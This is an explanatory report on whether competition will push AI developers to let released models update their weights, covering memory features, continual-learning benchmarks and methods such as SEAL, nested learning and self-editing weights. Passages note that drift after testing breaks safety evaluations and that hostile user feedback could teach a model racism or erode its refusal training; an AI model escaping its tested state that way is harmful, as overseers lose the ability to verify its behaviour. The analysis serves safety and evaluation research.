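# Will competition end the practice of freezing frontier AI models before release?

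## What a frozen model is, and what already changes after release

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks, which are huge webs of connected simple units. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another. The weights store what the model has learned. They start out random. In training, software repeatedly feeds text to the network, measures how far its output is from the output the developer wants, and shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Developers then adjust the weights further, often using people's ratings of the model's answers, so that the model behaves acceptably in public. After that, they stop changing the weights.

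A frozen model is a released model whose weights do not change in use. Transformer's news explainer *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of a user telling a chatbot that it did a good job, which has no effect on its weights. It is uncertain whether developers will keep freezing models, because a system with fixed weights cannot learn a job in quite the way a new employee does.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Training produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment. Testers inside the company, and sometimes at a government institute, examine that copy for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for unwanted behaviour. If the results satisfy the developer, it releases the same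 copy, so the results apply to the model people use. They apply until the next version, when testing starts again. Outsiders mostly have to trust that the model in use is the one that was tested, because companies disclose little about how often they replace the model behind a product.

The Initiative illustrates the alternative with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Under current practice, programmers work with a fixed CodeBot for months while its developers collect feedback, train a second version, test it and release it. If CodeBot instead learned from use, its weights would shift whenever a programmer accepted, rejected or corrected a suggestion. Six months later, its weights would differ from those of the version that passed the tests, though nobody would have decided to issue a new one. Such gradual change in abilities or behaviour after testing is called drift.

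### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers have an engineering reason to stop changing the weights. A neural network uses the same weights for many facts and skills, so training it only on new material can overwrite what it learned before, and earlier abilities can vanish suddenly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it still affects modern language models, with some evidence that it affects larger ones more.

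People forget too, but slowly. One common explanation is that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately, while the neocortex changes little by little. Language models have no such division between fast and slow learning. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training material with the new, and researchers are working on other methods, but none of this yet makes it safe to train a model on whatever its users type.

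If every piece of user feedback changed a model's weights, hostile users could teach it to be racist. Enough updates from well-meaning users would probably also erode its original training, including its training to refuse harmful requests, which is stored in the same weights as everything else.

### Four levels of change

An AI system can change even when its weights are fixed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) sorts AI systems by what carries their experience forward. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

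| Level | What carries experience forward | How long the effect lasts | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Each query stands alone | A translation tool that treats every sentence afresh |
| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | A user asks a chatbot for shorter answers and gets them for the rest of the chat |
| Storage-based | Notes or files kept outside the weights | Across sessions | A chatbot suggests meat-free recipes because its notes from last month record that the user is vegetarian |
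| Parameter-based | The weights, or the design of the system itself | Across sessions | CodeBot, if each correction changed its weights |

The storage-based level leaves the model itself unchanged, however good the stored notes are. It is still easy to confuse with learning in the ordinary sense. When a chatbot greets a returning user by name, software has looked up the name and added it to the text that the model reads before answering. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on clues tattooed on his skin.

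Real products combine levels, and some designs fall between them. Many systems fetch documents from an outside collection and add them to the model's text (retrieval-augmented generation). That is storage, but if the search index is also retrained over time, Pacchiardi and colleagues count that part as parameter-based. They exclude a customer's one-off retraining of a model on the customer's own data (fine-tuning) and the developer's release of a new version. Both change the weights through a deliberate act, whereas they are concerned with systems that adapt continuously without one.

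They call all three adaptive levels continual learning, including changes that disappear when a chat closes. This report uses continual learning only for persistent change in a deployed system caused by its own experience, and calls adaptation within a single session in-context learning. They also call a system frozen only if it has none of the three mechanisms, so by their definition ChatGPT is not frozen even if its weights never change. This report uses "frozen model" in the looser and more common sense of a model with fixed weights, even if the system around it stores notes.

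### The same idea in symbols

Pacchiardi and colleagues write that a system draws its output from

p(· | z, x)

where x is the input, such as a user's question, and z is the system's internal state: the weights, the conversation so far, any stored notes, and whatever else the system carries with it. The dot stands for any possible output and the bar means "given". The whole expression is therefore a list of probabilities over possible answers, given this state and this question.

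A state has two labels, s for the session and t for the turn within it. After each turn, the system computes its next state from the input, its own output and any feedback from the user or a tool. In a fully frozen system this step changes nothing, so z keeps its starting value in every session and turn, and the probabilities depend on x alone. The same question asked twice may get differently worded answers, because the system draws its answer at random, but the probabilities are the same for every user on every day. Testing before release relies heavily on this property, because it means that testers sample answers from the same probabilities the public will face.

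We can split z into the weights, θ, and everything else, m. A model that is frozen in the looser sense has a constant θ and a changing m. Two people who ask for a dinner recipe can send the same x to the same θ and still have different odds of getting a given answer, because m includes a note that one of them is vegetarian. Because of this storage, test results already don't carry over directly to use. Weight updates in deployment, meaning changes to a released model's weights in response to its use and without a new release, would change θ as well. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should track how a system changes over time as well as test it at release.

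### How far, how readable, how widely shared

How worrying a change is depends on more than where it is stored. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on AI agents that learn, draws three further distinctions that help in judging this, all of them matters of degree.

An update is bounded if it cannot take the system arbitrarily far from the tested checkpoint, however long the system keeps learning. A developer might cap the total change, or reload the tested weights at intervals. Bounding updates is harder in practice because a small change in weights can sometimes produce a large change in behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on drift as a possible rule but concedes that the proposal is undeveloped.

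A change is legible if people can read and edit it. A note in plain language is legible, but a shift across billions of weights is not, at least with today's tools. This matters when something goes wrong, because an operator can delete a harmful document from storage, but nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights reliably. Changes stored outside the weights are usually legible and changes to the weights usually aren't, but there can be exceptions. Researchers can give a system a memory made of numbers that no person can read, and they may one day learn to interpret some weight changes.

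Stored notes and weight updates can both stay with one customer or feed a single system that serves everybody. Shared updates are attractive because a useful lesson reaches every user at once, but so does a mistake, whereas a mistake in one person's notes affects only that person. The post treats opaque memory shared across many copies of a model as an added danger, and expresses hope that companies will not release agents with unbounded updates to the general public.

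If a system's weights are fixed, deleting its notes restores the model that testers evaluated. This is a strong advantage of storing notes as text, but only if someone deletes them. An assistant with months of notes about a person's work may behave in ways that tests with an empty memory could not show.

### What leading products do now

As of early October 2026, the three best-known chatbots all have stored memory, and all three companies have taken it well beyond paying customers.

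OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024, at first as a list of facts, most of which the user had asked it to save. In April 2025 it added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and writes notes without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a new version that also revises notes as time passes, so that by August a trip planned for July is recorded as having happened. OpenAI says it cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them the feature. The new version launched first for paying users in the United States and has since reached more countries and plans, according to *Neue Memory-Funktion*, from the Austrian outlet Kosmo. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system has stored, which makes the memory legible, though less directly than if they could open the notes themselves.

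Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, describes Claude's memory as a list of short files, sorted by topic, which the user can read, edit or delete. Memory is on by default for free users and individual subscribers, but off on company plans until an administrator turns it on. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that a full reset permanently deletes everything stored. Free users got memory only in March. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that Anthropic was then trying to keep a rush of new users, and that ChatGPT's free plan already had the feature.

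Google also gave Gemini subscribers memory of past chats in 2025. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that free users everywhere except Europe were starting to receive it, and PPC Land dates the British launch to 29 April. This memory, too, works outside the model's weights. For its broader personalisation feature, which draws on email and photos, Google describes software that selects relevant pieces of a user's data and adds them to the text the model reads.

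Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, have started to pool what they store. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reports that on 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced a process for business customers that it, too, calls dreaming. The process reviews past sessions of a customer's agents, looks for recurring mistakes and workable methods, and rewrites the agents' stored memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that customers can inspect the changes before they take effect or let them through automatically. Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in its own tests. That figure comes from a customer through the vendor, with no details of the tasks, so it is weak evidence of how much dreaming helps, but it does suggest that an agent can learn something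 about a job from notes alone.

Conversations can still affect the weights of a later version, which the developer can test before release. According to Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026), ChatGPT has a separate setting that controls whether OpenAI may use a person's chats to improve its models.

The least clear case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk promised that Grok 4.20 would improve every week through "rapid learning". *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a post on the blog of the shop Basenor, took this to mean that the model might be adapting as people used it. But AIgazine describes weekly release notes, which sounds more like a quick series of ordinary releases. Searches turned up no statement from xAI that settles the question.

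They also found no other frontier developer that says it updates a general model's weights from live use without a new release. The lack of such statements is only weak evidence that no developer does this, particularly with models that companies use only internally. The line between updating a model from live use and releasing a new one may also blur. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has updated its specialist model Composer on data from live use as often as every five hours. Each of those updates can be called a release, but five hours leaves little time to test the new weights before customers get them, and that testing is what matters for safety.

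Developers of general models have so far been able to add memory without changing the weights. This could continue indefinitely if notes, files and long conversations are enough for an agent to master a job. If they are not, a company whose released models update their weights as they work could sell something its rivals lack, and those rivals might feel pressure to do the same.

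## Whether economically useful agents must learn on the job

Arguments about learning on the job often conflate three claims. The first is that an agent would be more useful if it learned from its work, which almost nobody disputes. The second, that agents can't do most valuable jobs unless they learn, is much harder to show. The third, that the learning has to take place in the weights rather than in notes or a long conversation, is harder still to show. This third claim must be true for frozen models to face a limit that better memory can't remove.

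### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has made the best-known case for all three claims. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) starts from the more than a hundred hours he spent building small tools that used models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) Although these short language tasks ought to suit a language model, he rated the results five out of ten. The models didn't improve from there, whereas his human editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

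Patel compares refining a prompt to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never touched the instrument. Each student makes one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next. Patel argues that no instructions would be good enough. He grants that models improve within a session. Once he has rewritten a few paragraphs of a draft, the model's suggestions for the next one get better. But the improvement is lost when the session ends, and summaries leave out too much of it. After Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had condensed a long session, it would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the summary omitted the reason for it.

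Developers try to work around this by teaching skills before release, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that developers now buy practice environments for web browsers and for financial modelling in Excel. He argues that most of this training would be pointless if developers expected models to learn on the job soon. One answer is that learning a common tool once is more efficient than relearning it in every office. Patel accepts that for browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

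He illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel agrees, but argues that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it doesn't pay to build a training pipeline for every small task in every laboratory. A new lab assistant needs only an explanation and some practice to learn such a task.

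Patel's third essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, argues that developers can teach a skill in advance only if the task is repeatable as well as checkable. In programming, a developer can make a thousand copies of an unfinished piece of software and set an agent to work on each, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have been slow to master ordinary computer use, even though it is easy to check whether an order arrived. Developers can build imitation websites instead, and AI programmers may soon do that for them.

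Nobody can simulate a new business, a lawsuit or an election campaign well enough for practice. The result may take months or years, and nobody can replay the events with one decision changed to see what mattered. People cope because they learn a lot from a few experiences. By Patel's figure, models in training use their examples about a millionth as efficiently, so they learn very little without repetition.

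The argument depends most on the premise that practice on thousands of repeatable tasks won't produce a general ability to pick up new ones. Developers are betting that it will. After more of this training, models already handle longer and more varied tasks and learn better within a session. The cost of inefficient training is also spread over billions of sessions, so it matters less than how well the finished model learns in use. Patel calls the outcome an open empirical question. He bases his doubt on a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short texts may do worse on long ones. That is weak evidence for a claim about businesses and elections, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

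He also argues that models must learn from use by updating their weights, because they can't keep an ever-growing record of everything users have shown them, and because people seem to generalise better by compressing what they learn. Serving users takes 30 to 50 percent of a developer's computing power, and none of that work improves the model. This shows that learning from use would be valuable, but not that an agent must do it to be useful.

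### Byrnes on ideas that are new to the model

The researcher Steven Byrnes has a more specific reason to think that weights must change. In the discussion under his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) removed, along with everything that derives from it. The model would then get a stack of linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Byrnes predicts that it would fail on hard questions that the books don't answer directly.

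His reason is that a language model can take only a limited number of steps in sequence to choose each token, a word or part of a word. It passes information through a fixed number of layers, in order, and nothing can return from a later layer to an earlier one during that pass. A reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors, and Byrnes thinks there aren't enough layers to build up such a chain from nothing. The model can write notes to itself, but in his view these only make the textbook longer, and the model must still interpret it from scratch at each token, using the same weights. A human student can use her notes after a few weeks because her brain has changed in the meantime.

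One commenter replied that writing a token carries the result of the late layers back to the first layer. A model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and the stored results of reading them would then have much the same effect as changed weights. The commenter conceded that current models would fail the linear algebra test and that learning this way might be very inefficient. The commenter and Byrnes disagree about whether any text could explain a long chain of new ideas well enough for a model to use them within one pass. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment.

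Even if he is right, few jobs require learning an entire unfamiliar science. The same commenter suggested that AI research might not require it either, since the model already knows the mathematics and programming it needs from training. An accountant who joins a new company has to learn its ledgers but already knows accounting. Byrnes's argument does apply to ordinary work when the unfamiliar parts depend on one another, as in a large private codebase with its own conventions. He says models tend to fail more often in such cases.

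### Six months of experience as text

The main alternative is to give a frozen model enough text. HunterJay's *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes an agent that writes short notes and detailed documentation at the end of each task. The notes, such as the language a customer prefers, stay in its context window permanently, while the documentation goes into files it can open when needed.

Products already do something like this, but not very well. HunterJay thinks this is because such notes are hard to write. The model must work out what it learned during the session, since a fresh copy will lack only that, and guess how the copy will interpret the notes. In an untested sketch, HunterJay suggests that developers could train this skill directly. One copy would do a task and write notes, and fresh copies would use the notes on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward would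 depend on how well all the copies did, minus a penalty for long notes. Including unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore the notes.

To estimate how much the notes would have to hold, suppose an agent reads 200,000 tokens a day for 125 working days, or 25 million tokens in about six months. Patel says employers often report that a new employee takes six months to become worth the cost.

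200,000 × 125 = 25,000,000 tokens

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives a figure of the same order, about 35 million tokens for a year of a person's reading and thinking. Watching a screen for 125 eight-hour days would take far more, 1.8 billion tokens at Epoch AI's rate of two screenshots a second and 250 tokens per screenshot.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, can take in 1 million tokens, and HunterJay treated that as the current length in early 2026. Our agent would fill that window in five days. Google had a version of an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, that could take in 10 million tokens, enough for 50 days, but chose not to release it because of the cost. Epoch AI found that context lengths had been growing about thirtyfold a year. At that pace, 1 million would have become 25 million in less than a year, so HunterJay's figure suggests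 that growth in products on sale has slowed.

Models can also lose track of a task well before their context window is full. Epoch AI cites Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Some models began acting erratically and lost large sums with plenty of room left in the window. These were older models, and further training on long tasks may well have helped since, so the result doesn't establish a lasting limit. But it does show that the advertised length of a context window is a poor guide to how much of it a model can use.

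The agent therefore has to compress what it reads. HunterJay sets aside half of a million-token window for the task at hand and half for permanent notes. If the agent adds 10,000 tokens of notes a day, it runs out of room after 50 days. If it adds 1,000, the room lasts 500 days, and our agent would need only 125,000 tokens for its six months. But its notes would then hold only one token for every 200 it had read, and it would have to know when to look up the rest.

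Keeping notes seems workable for facts, such as where a company keeps its contracts or which supplier delivers late, but less convincing for skill. A commenter objected that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but can't learn to play like a master that way, because mastery can't be looked up. HunterJay answered that a model could write down why it lost and that later copies would play better with those notes. They may play better and still be nowhere near a master. But HunterJay expects general gains in capability to come from new releases every few months rather than from notes, with each release inheriting the old notes and improving them. An agent could then stay useful in a job for years even though every model it ran on was frozen.

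### Specialised models and other limits

Developers can also change a model's weights for a particular trade and then freeze them again, so that each version is still a fixed model that someone could test. Another comment under HunterJay's post describes a legal AI company that fine-tunes a general model for law and then for each country's law. Large firms could specialise it further for their own departments. The commenter thinks companies do little of this now because general models improve so quickly that a specialised one is soon out of date.

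The economics are worse for a small business, and Patel's macrophage example is strongest here. Specialisation needs data, and a widespread occupation can supply a lot of it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calculates that a thousand people in one occupation would produce about 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months. However, it assumes that AI has by then invented a learning method far more efficient than today's. It also expects skills specific to one role to take longer to learn, because the system would have to shadow the one person who does the job, and many companies may refuse to share their records.

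The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Patel gave up on existing tools too early. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to the 2025 essay, he suggests giving the model a collection of Patel's past edits at the start of each session, and writing the reason for an optimisation into the code, where the model will find it in the next session. He also doubts the saxophone comparison, because a user can restart a frozen model from the same state a thousand times and keep whatever works, which a teacher can't do with a student. Companies also spend years training people, so a fair comparison would allow a similar investment in an AI system.

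Mowshowitz also quotes a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who agrees with much of Patel's essay. Greenblatt considers learning on the job very useful but thinks that, for most valuable tasks, other weaknesses limited the models first. In programming, the models of mid-2025 couldn't match a person who had three hours, usually because they were poor at acting independently or got confused. For Patel's podcast work, he thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough. He also sees no difference in kind between reinforcement learning and the way people learn at work, which he thinks is mostly noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they can improve gradually at both.

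### Benchmarks of learning across tasks

An ordinary benchmark can't separate learning from general ability, because a stronger model may do better without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues' *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tries to avoid this problem with six areas of work, including database queries, strategic games and disease forecasting. Each has a hidden pattern that a model could not have learned in training, so an agent improves only if it uses its earlier attempts. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes FutureSim, by Goel and colleagues, which gives agents news in the order it appeared and has them forecast events. The paper extends this approach to AI research with a series of projects in which an agent writes and runs its own experiments.

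Other studies isolate the effect of experience by comparing agents with and without it. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents work through five sequences of 100 tasks, either carrying a library of skills from one task to the next or handling each task separately. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) runs 20 models through 18 environments with and without experience. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also tests the simplest use of long context, giving the agent the full record of its earlier attempts until the context is full. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents with frozen weights on office work done alongside people, using 16,125 marking criteria.

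If a model succeeds at a task when experience reaches it only as text, then text is enough for that task. Failure doesn't show that the model's weights must change, because the agent may have taken bad notes. To find out whether they must, researchers have to try both text and weight updates on the same problem.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) does this with eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The model learns in K stages, and after each one the researchers test it on all of them. They write R<sub>i,j</sub> for its accuracy on stage j after it has learned stages 1 to i, with R<sub>0,j</sub> for its accuracy before any learning. Two averages summarise the results:

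Backward transfer = average of (R<sub>K,k</sub> − R<sub>k,k</sub>) for k = 1 to K − 1

Forward transfer = average of (R<sub>k−1,k</sub> − R<sub>0,k</sub>) for k = 2 to K

Backward transfer is the model's final accuracy on a stage minus its accuracy just after learning that stage, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much the earlier stages helped with a stage the model hadn't yet reached. For an employee, backward transfer would measure how well they remember last month's work, and forward transfer would measure how much that work prepared them for next month's.

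The table compares rewriting a model's instructions or notes with retraining its weights. Self-distillation is a form of retraining that steers the model towards its own earlier answers.

| What changes | Rewriting instructions or notes | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | One method improved by almost 40 percent on finance, then lost nearly all of it after biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting accuracy on all three |
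| Facts in four monthly copies of Wikipedia | Largest gains on changed facts, but in one method the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Reinforcement learning gained up to 6.2 points on changed facts and kept the unchanged ones; self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| Share prices after company filings, 2015 to 2020 | No useful gain on future years | Self-distillation reached about 62 percent on future years, from about 50; reinforcement learning got worse |
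| Linked tasks in a copy of Gmail, three steps long | Success rose from 32.4 to 46.5 percent in a model with 32 billion weights | Success rose from zero to 40 percent in the model with 8 billion |

The paper concludes that rewriting the prompt isn't enough in most of these settings. This result is the most direct evidence here that weights matter, but it has weaknesses. How well notes work depends on the abilities of the models that write and read them, and Qwen3-8B, which ran without step-by-step reasoning, is far weaker than the models companies sell for demanding work. Some of the forgetting in the prompt methods also comes from the test's design, which carries forward a single evolving set of instructions. A real product could save the finance instructions before moving on to biology and reload them later. In the Gmail test, the small model trained on a stronger model's successful attempts,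 so its improvement doesn't show that a model can learn from its own work. Neither approach did better in every setting, and changing the weights sometimes damaged knowledge that should have stayed the same.

Experience can also mislead an agent that doesn't notice its job has changed. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), agents worked out the rules of a simulated business that changed three times. After each change, some agents revised what they had learned and others started over. Revising worked better after the first two changes. After the third, starting over worked better for every model tested, by 2.84 to 10.23 points, because the agents with experience kept applying a rule that no longer existed.

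### What frozen models already do and earn

Patel's strongest evidence that AI models lacked something essential in 2025 was their developers' low revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, he wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress*, and companies would pay trillions for models that could replace them. He put developers' revenue about four orders of magnitude lower. He rejected slow adoption as the explanation, arguing that an AI worker as capable as a person would be easier to hire than a person because it could read a company's files in minutes and the company would already know how well other copies worked.

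The gap has since narrowed a great deal. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had topped $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). That is still less than a hundredth of what knowledge workers earn, so it doesn't refute Patel's claim that models can't replace most of them. But he had expected revenue to reach the hundreds of billions by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. Anthropic alone has come a good part of the way to that level, apparently with models whose weights stay fixed in use.

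Models can also complete longer tasks now. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the longest that METR's tests can measure reliably. Greenblatt had described models that couldn't match a person given three hours. Developers have since removed much of that weakness without having models learn in use, which fits his diagnosis.

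But sixteen hours is two working days, and a two-day task can come with everything the worker needs to know. Patel is concerned with what an employee learns over months and never writes down. The claim that agents must learn on the job already looks wrong for at least a large share of tasks in programming and other work that leaves a full written record. It is more plausible for jobs like running a campaign or editing for one audience, where feedback is slow and much of the skill is unwritten. Whether such jobs also require changes to the model's weights remains open, because the case for that still rests mainly on an experiment nobody had run and on tests of a small model.

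## Methods for updating a released model, and how near they are

Developers gain nothing by letting a released model learn unless the updating method works. An agent in a job would need a method that keeps working over many updates. Its weights might change every night for a year, and each change would have to add something useful without damaging what the agent learned earlier or in its original training. Since 2025, researchers have published three kinds of method that improve a model in small experiments. None has been shown to work over so many updates, mainly because nobody has published a test that long.

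### Models that write their own training data

A model trained directly on a document learns surprisingly little of its content. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method that has the model write notes on the document and then trains it on those notes. The paper compares this with studying for an exam, where many students do better if they first rewrite the material as notes.

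The model reads a passage and lists its implications. Software trains the model on the list, changing only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the text. To improve the lists, the researchers had the model write several for each passage, trained a separate copy of the model on each, and used reinforcement learning to favour the kind of list that led to the best score on the questions.

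With this training, accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5 to 47.0 percent in a model with 7 billion weights. Training on the model's own notes also worked better than training on notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model. On visual puzzles, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to vary its training examples and how fast to learn from them. It succeeded in 72.5 percent of attempts, against 20 percent before reinforcement learning and none when its weights stayed fixed. But the test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles the model could solve with the right settings.

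SEAL needs questions with known answers while it learns to write good notes, and workplace documents rarely come with these. *STABLE* (2025), which builds on SEAL, points out that SEAL also has no safeguard against catastrophic forgetting. It accepts each update without checking what the model forgets, so a series of updates can erase what the model learned from earlier ones. *STABLE* adds a gate that tests each proposed update and rejects it or scales it down if it would make the model forget too much.

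### Moving recent experience into slower weights

Google Research has worked on forgetting more directly, by changing the network's design. In a standard language model, the attention mechanism adapts to every new token but keeps nothing once the session ends. The feedforward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training, don't change while the model is in use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Hope, which adds a chain of blocks that update at different rates between these two extremes.

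Each block keeps its weights, θ, fixed for C steps and then makes one correction based on everything it processed in that time:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − sum of (η<sub>t</sub> × g<sub>t</sub>) over the last C steps

Here g<sub>t</sub> is the correction from step t, and the learning rate η<sub>t</sub> sets how much of it to apply. A block with a larger C changes less often, so it learns more slowly and retains what it has learned for longer. Developers can start from an existing model's weights and slow drift by setting the learning rate near zero, which keeps the blocks close to those weights, though small steps can still add up.

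Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), raised the possibility of avoiding catastrophic forgetting completely. But in the follow-up paper, *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) write that Hope only postpones forgetting, because new knowledge still has to fit into the same number of weights. Their remedy is a scheduled two-stage offline phase, which they call sleep.

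If a fast block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next block every 10,000, the fast block will change ten times before the slower one changes once, so anything worth keeping has to move to the slower block before each change. When a change is due, the software calculates the fast block's new weights without installing them. It then adds a small group of fresh weights to the slower block and trains only those, until the model with the change behaves like the model without it. The old version generates the text that the new version learns to imitate, so this stage needs no outside data. The software then installs the change and clears the temporary weights that the fast block had gained in earlier cycles.

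The second stage, dreaming, is a modified form of SEAL. (OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for unrelated features that rewrite stored notes.) The model generates practice samples about what it has recently taken in, while the software routes some of the processing through randomly chosen parts of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the samples that seem most useful for training, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. It then rewards the model for the samples that led to an improvement. As with SEAL, someone has to supply a measure of improvement.

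In the most relevant experiment, models learned two languages they hadn't seen in training, Manchu and then Kalamang, and were tested on translation from both. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of what it had gained. Ordinary fine-tuning did even worse on at least one of the languages. The version with three consolidation stages scored nearly as well as it had when it learned each language separately. This is good evidence that the method reduces forgetting, but the test covered only two languages, and a released model would have to keep learning for much longer.

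Other results are positive but often less impressive than they look:

- On questions about a single passage, the full system reached 48.9 percent, against 46.7 for SEAL. Without dreaming it managed only 35.7, so most of the gain came from the part based on SEAL.
- With 200 passages it reached 46.2 percent, against 43.2 for SEAL. However, the model learned all 200 in one training run, which says little about 200 updates made one after another.
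- On the visual puzzles it scored 80 percent, against SEAL's 72.5. If Behrouz and colleagues made the same number of attempts as the original experiment, the difference is three successes out of forty.
- On one set of competition mathematics problems, a model with 8 billion weights improved from 73.8 to 79.2 percent. On another it went from 68.1 to 69.0.

The system also scored almost perfectly on a test that hides facts in up to 10 million tokens of text. But finding and combining planted facts is much easier than learning a job, and the researchers had trained their model for this test, unlike the GPT-4 models they compared it with.

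The design may also run out of capacity. Each block passes the contents of its temporary weights to a slower block and then clears them, but the slowest block has no slower one to pass them to. Over years of use, it would presumably fill up or have to overwrite what it had already stored, and the published experiments are too short to show what happens then.

Google publicised the work in a post on 27 October 2026. Search Engine Journal reported that the post didn't say how much computing a sleep cycle takes or mention plans to use the method in a product, and that nobody outside the team had replicated the results. Google's experiments supplied new facts in documents rather than in conversations with users, which are messier and sometimes hostile. A separate paper by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, also called *Language Models Need Sleep*, describes a related method that moves recent context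 into fast-changing weights before clearing it. Their work shows that other researchers find the idea promising, but it doesn't confirm Google's results, because they tested their own design on artificial tasks.

### Models that edit their weights directly

SEAL and sleep both change weights through training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues reported that a model could improve itself without training, by writing code that changes its weights. They used four sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models.

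In each session, the model has access to its weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a programming environment that blocks the usual training tools. The model can run itself up to 20 times to compare its answers with and without an edit. In the main experiment, the researchers' software also tests the final edit on practice problems that the model can't see, and the model then chooses to submit or withdraw the edit.

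The version with 27 billion weights found that nearly all its finished answers were right, and that it was losing marks because many answers ran out of tokens. Sometimes it had already reached the solution but kept repeating that it was about to write it down. Its best edit added 0.5 to one setting in all 48 layers of a certain type, which makes those layers discard earlier text faster. Accuracy on 490 new problems, each answered eight times, rose from 57.2 to 63.8 percent.

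That is a real gain, and the statistics behind it look sound. But the improvement in accuracy probably comes mostly from finishing more answers, since the share that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 percentage points, from 33.6 to 26.1 percent. The model didn't learn any new mathematics, and the experiment doesn't show that this kind of editing could teach it a company's procedures or a customer's preferences.

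Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over eight sessions, but no edit built on an earlier one. The model withdrew from five sessions, and the edits it submitted in the other three scored 57.8, 61.3 and 63.8 percent. Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last. If the sessions had run in the opposite order, the same three edits would have made the model in use worse each time after the first. Three different scores would fall in rising order by chance one time in six.

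These tests also provide little evidence about forgetting. Of 3,920 answers, 439 changed from wrong to right with the best edit, and 182 changed from right to wrong. Some of those changes are due to chance, since the model draws its answers at random. The test problems were all mathematics, so damage to the model's writing or to its refusal of harmful requests wouldn't have shown up.

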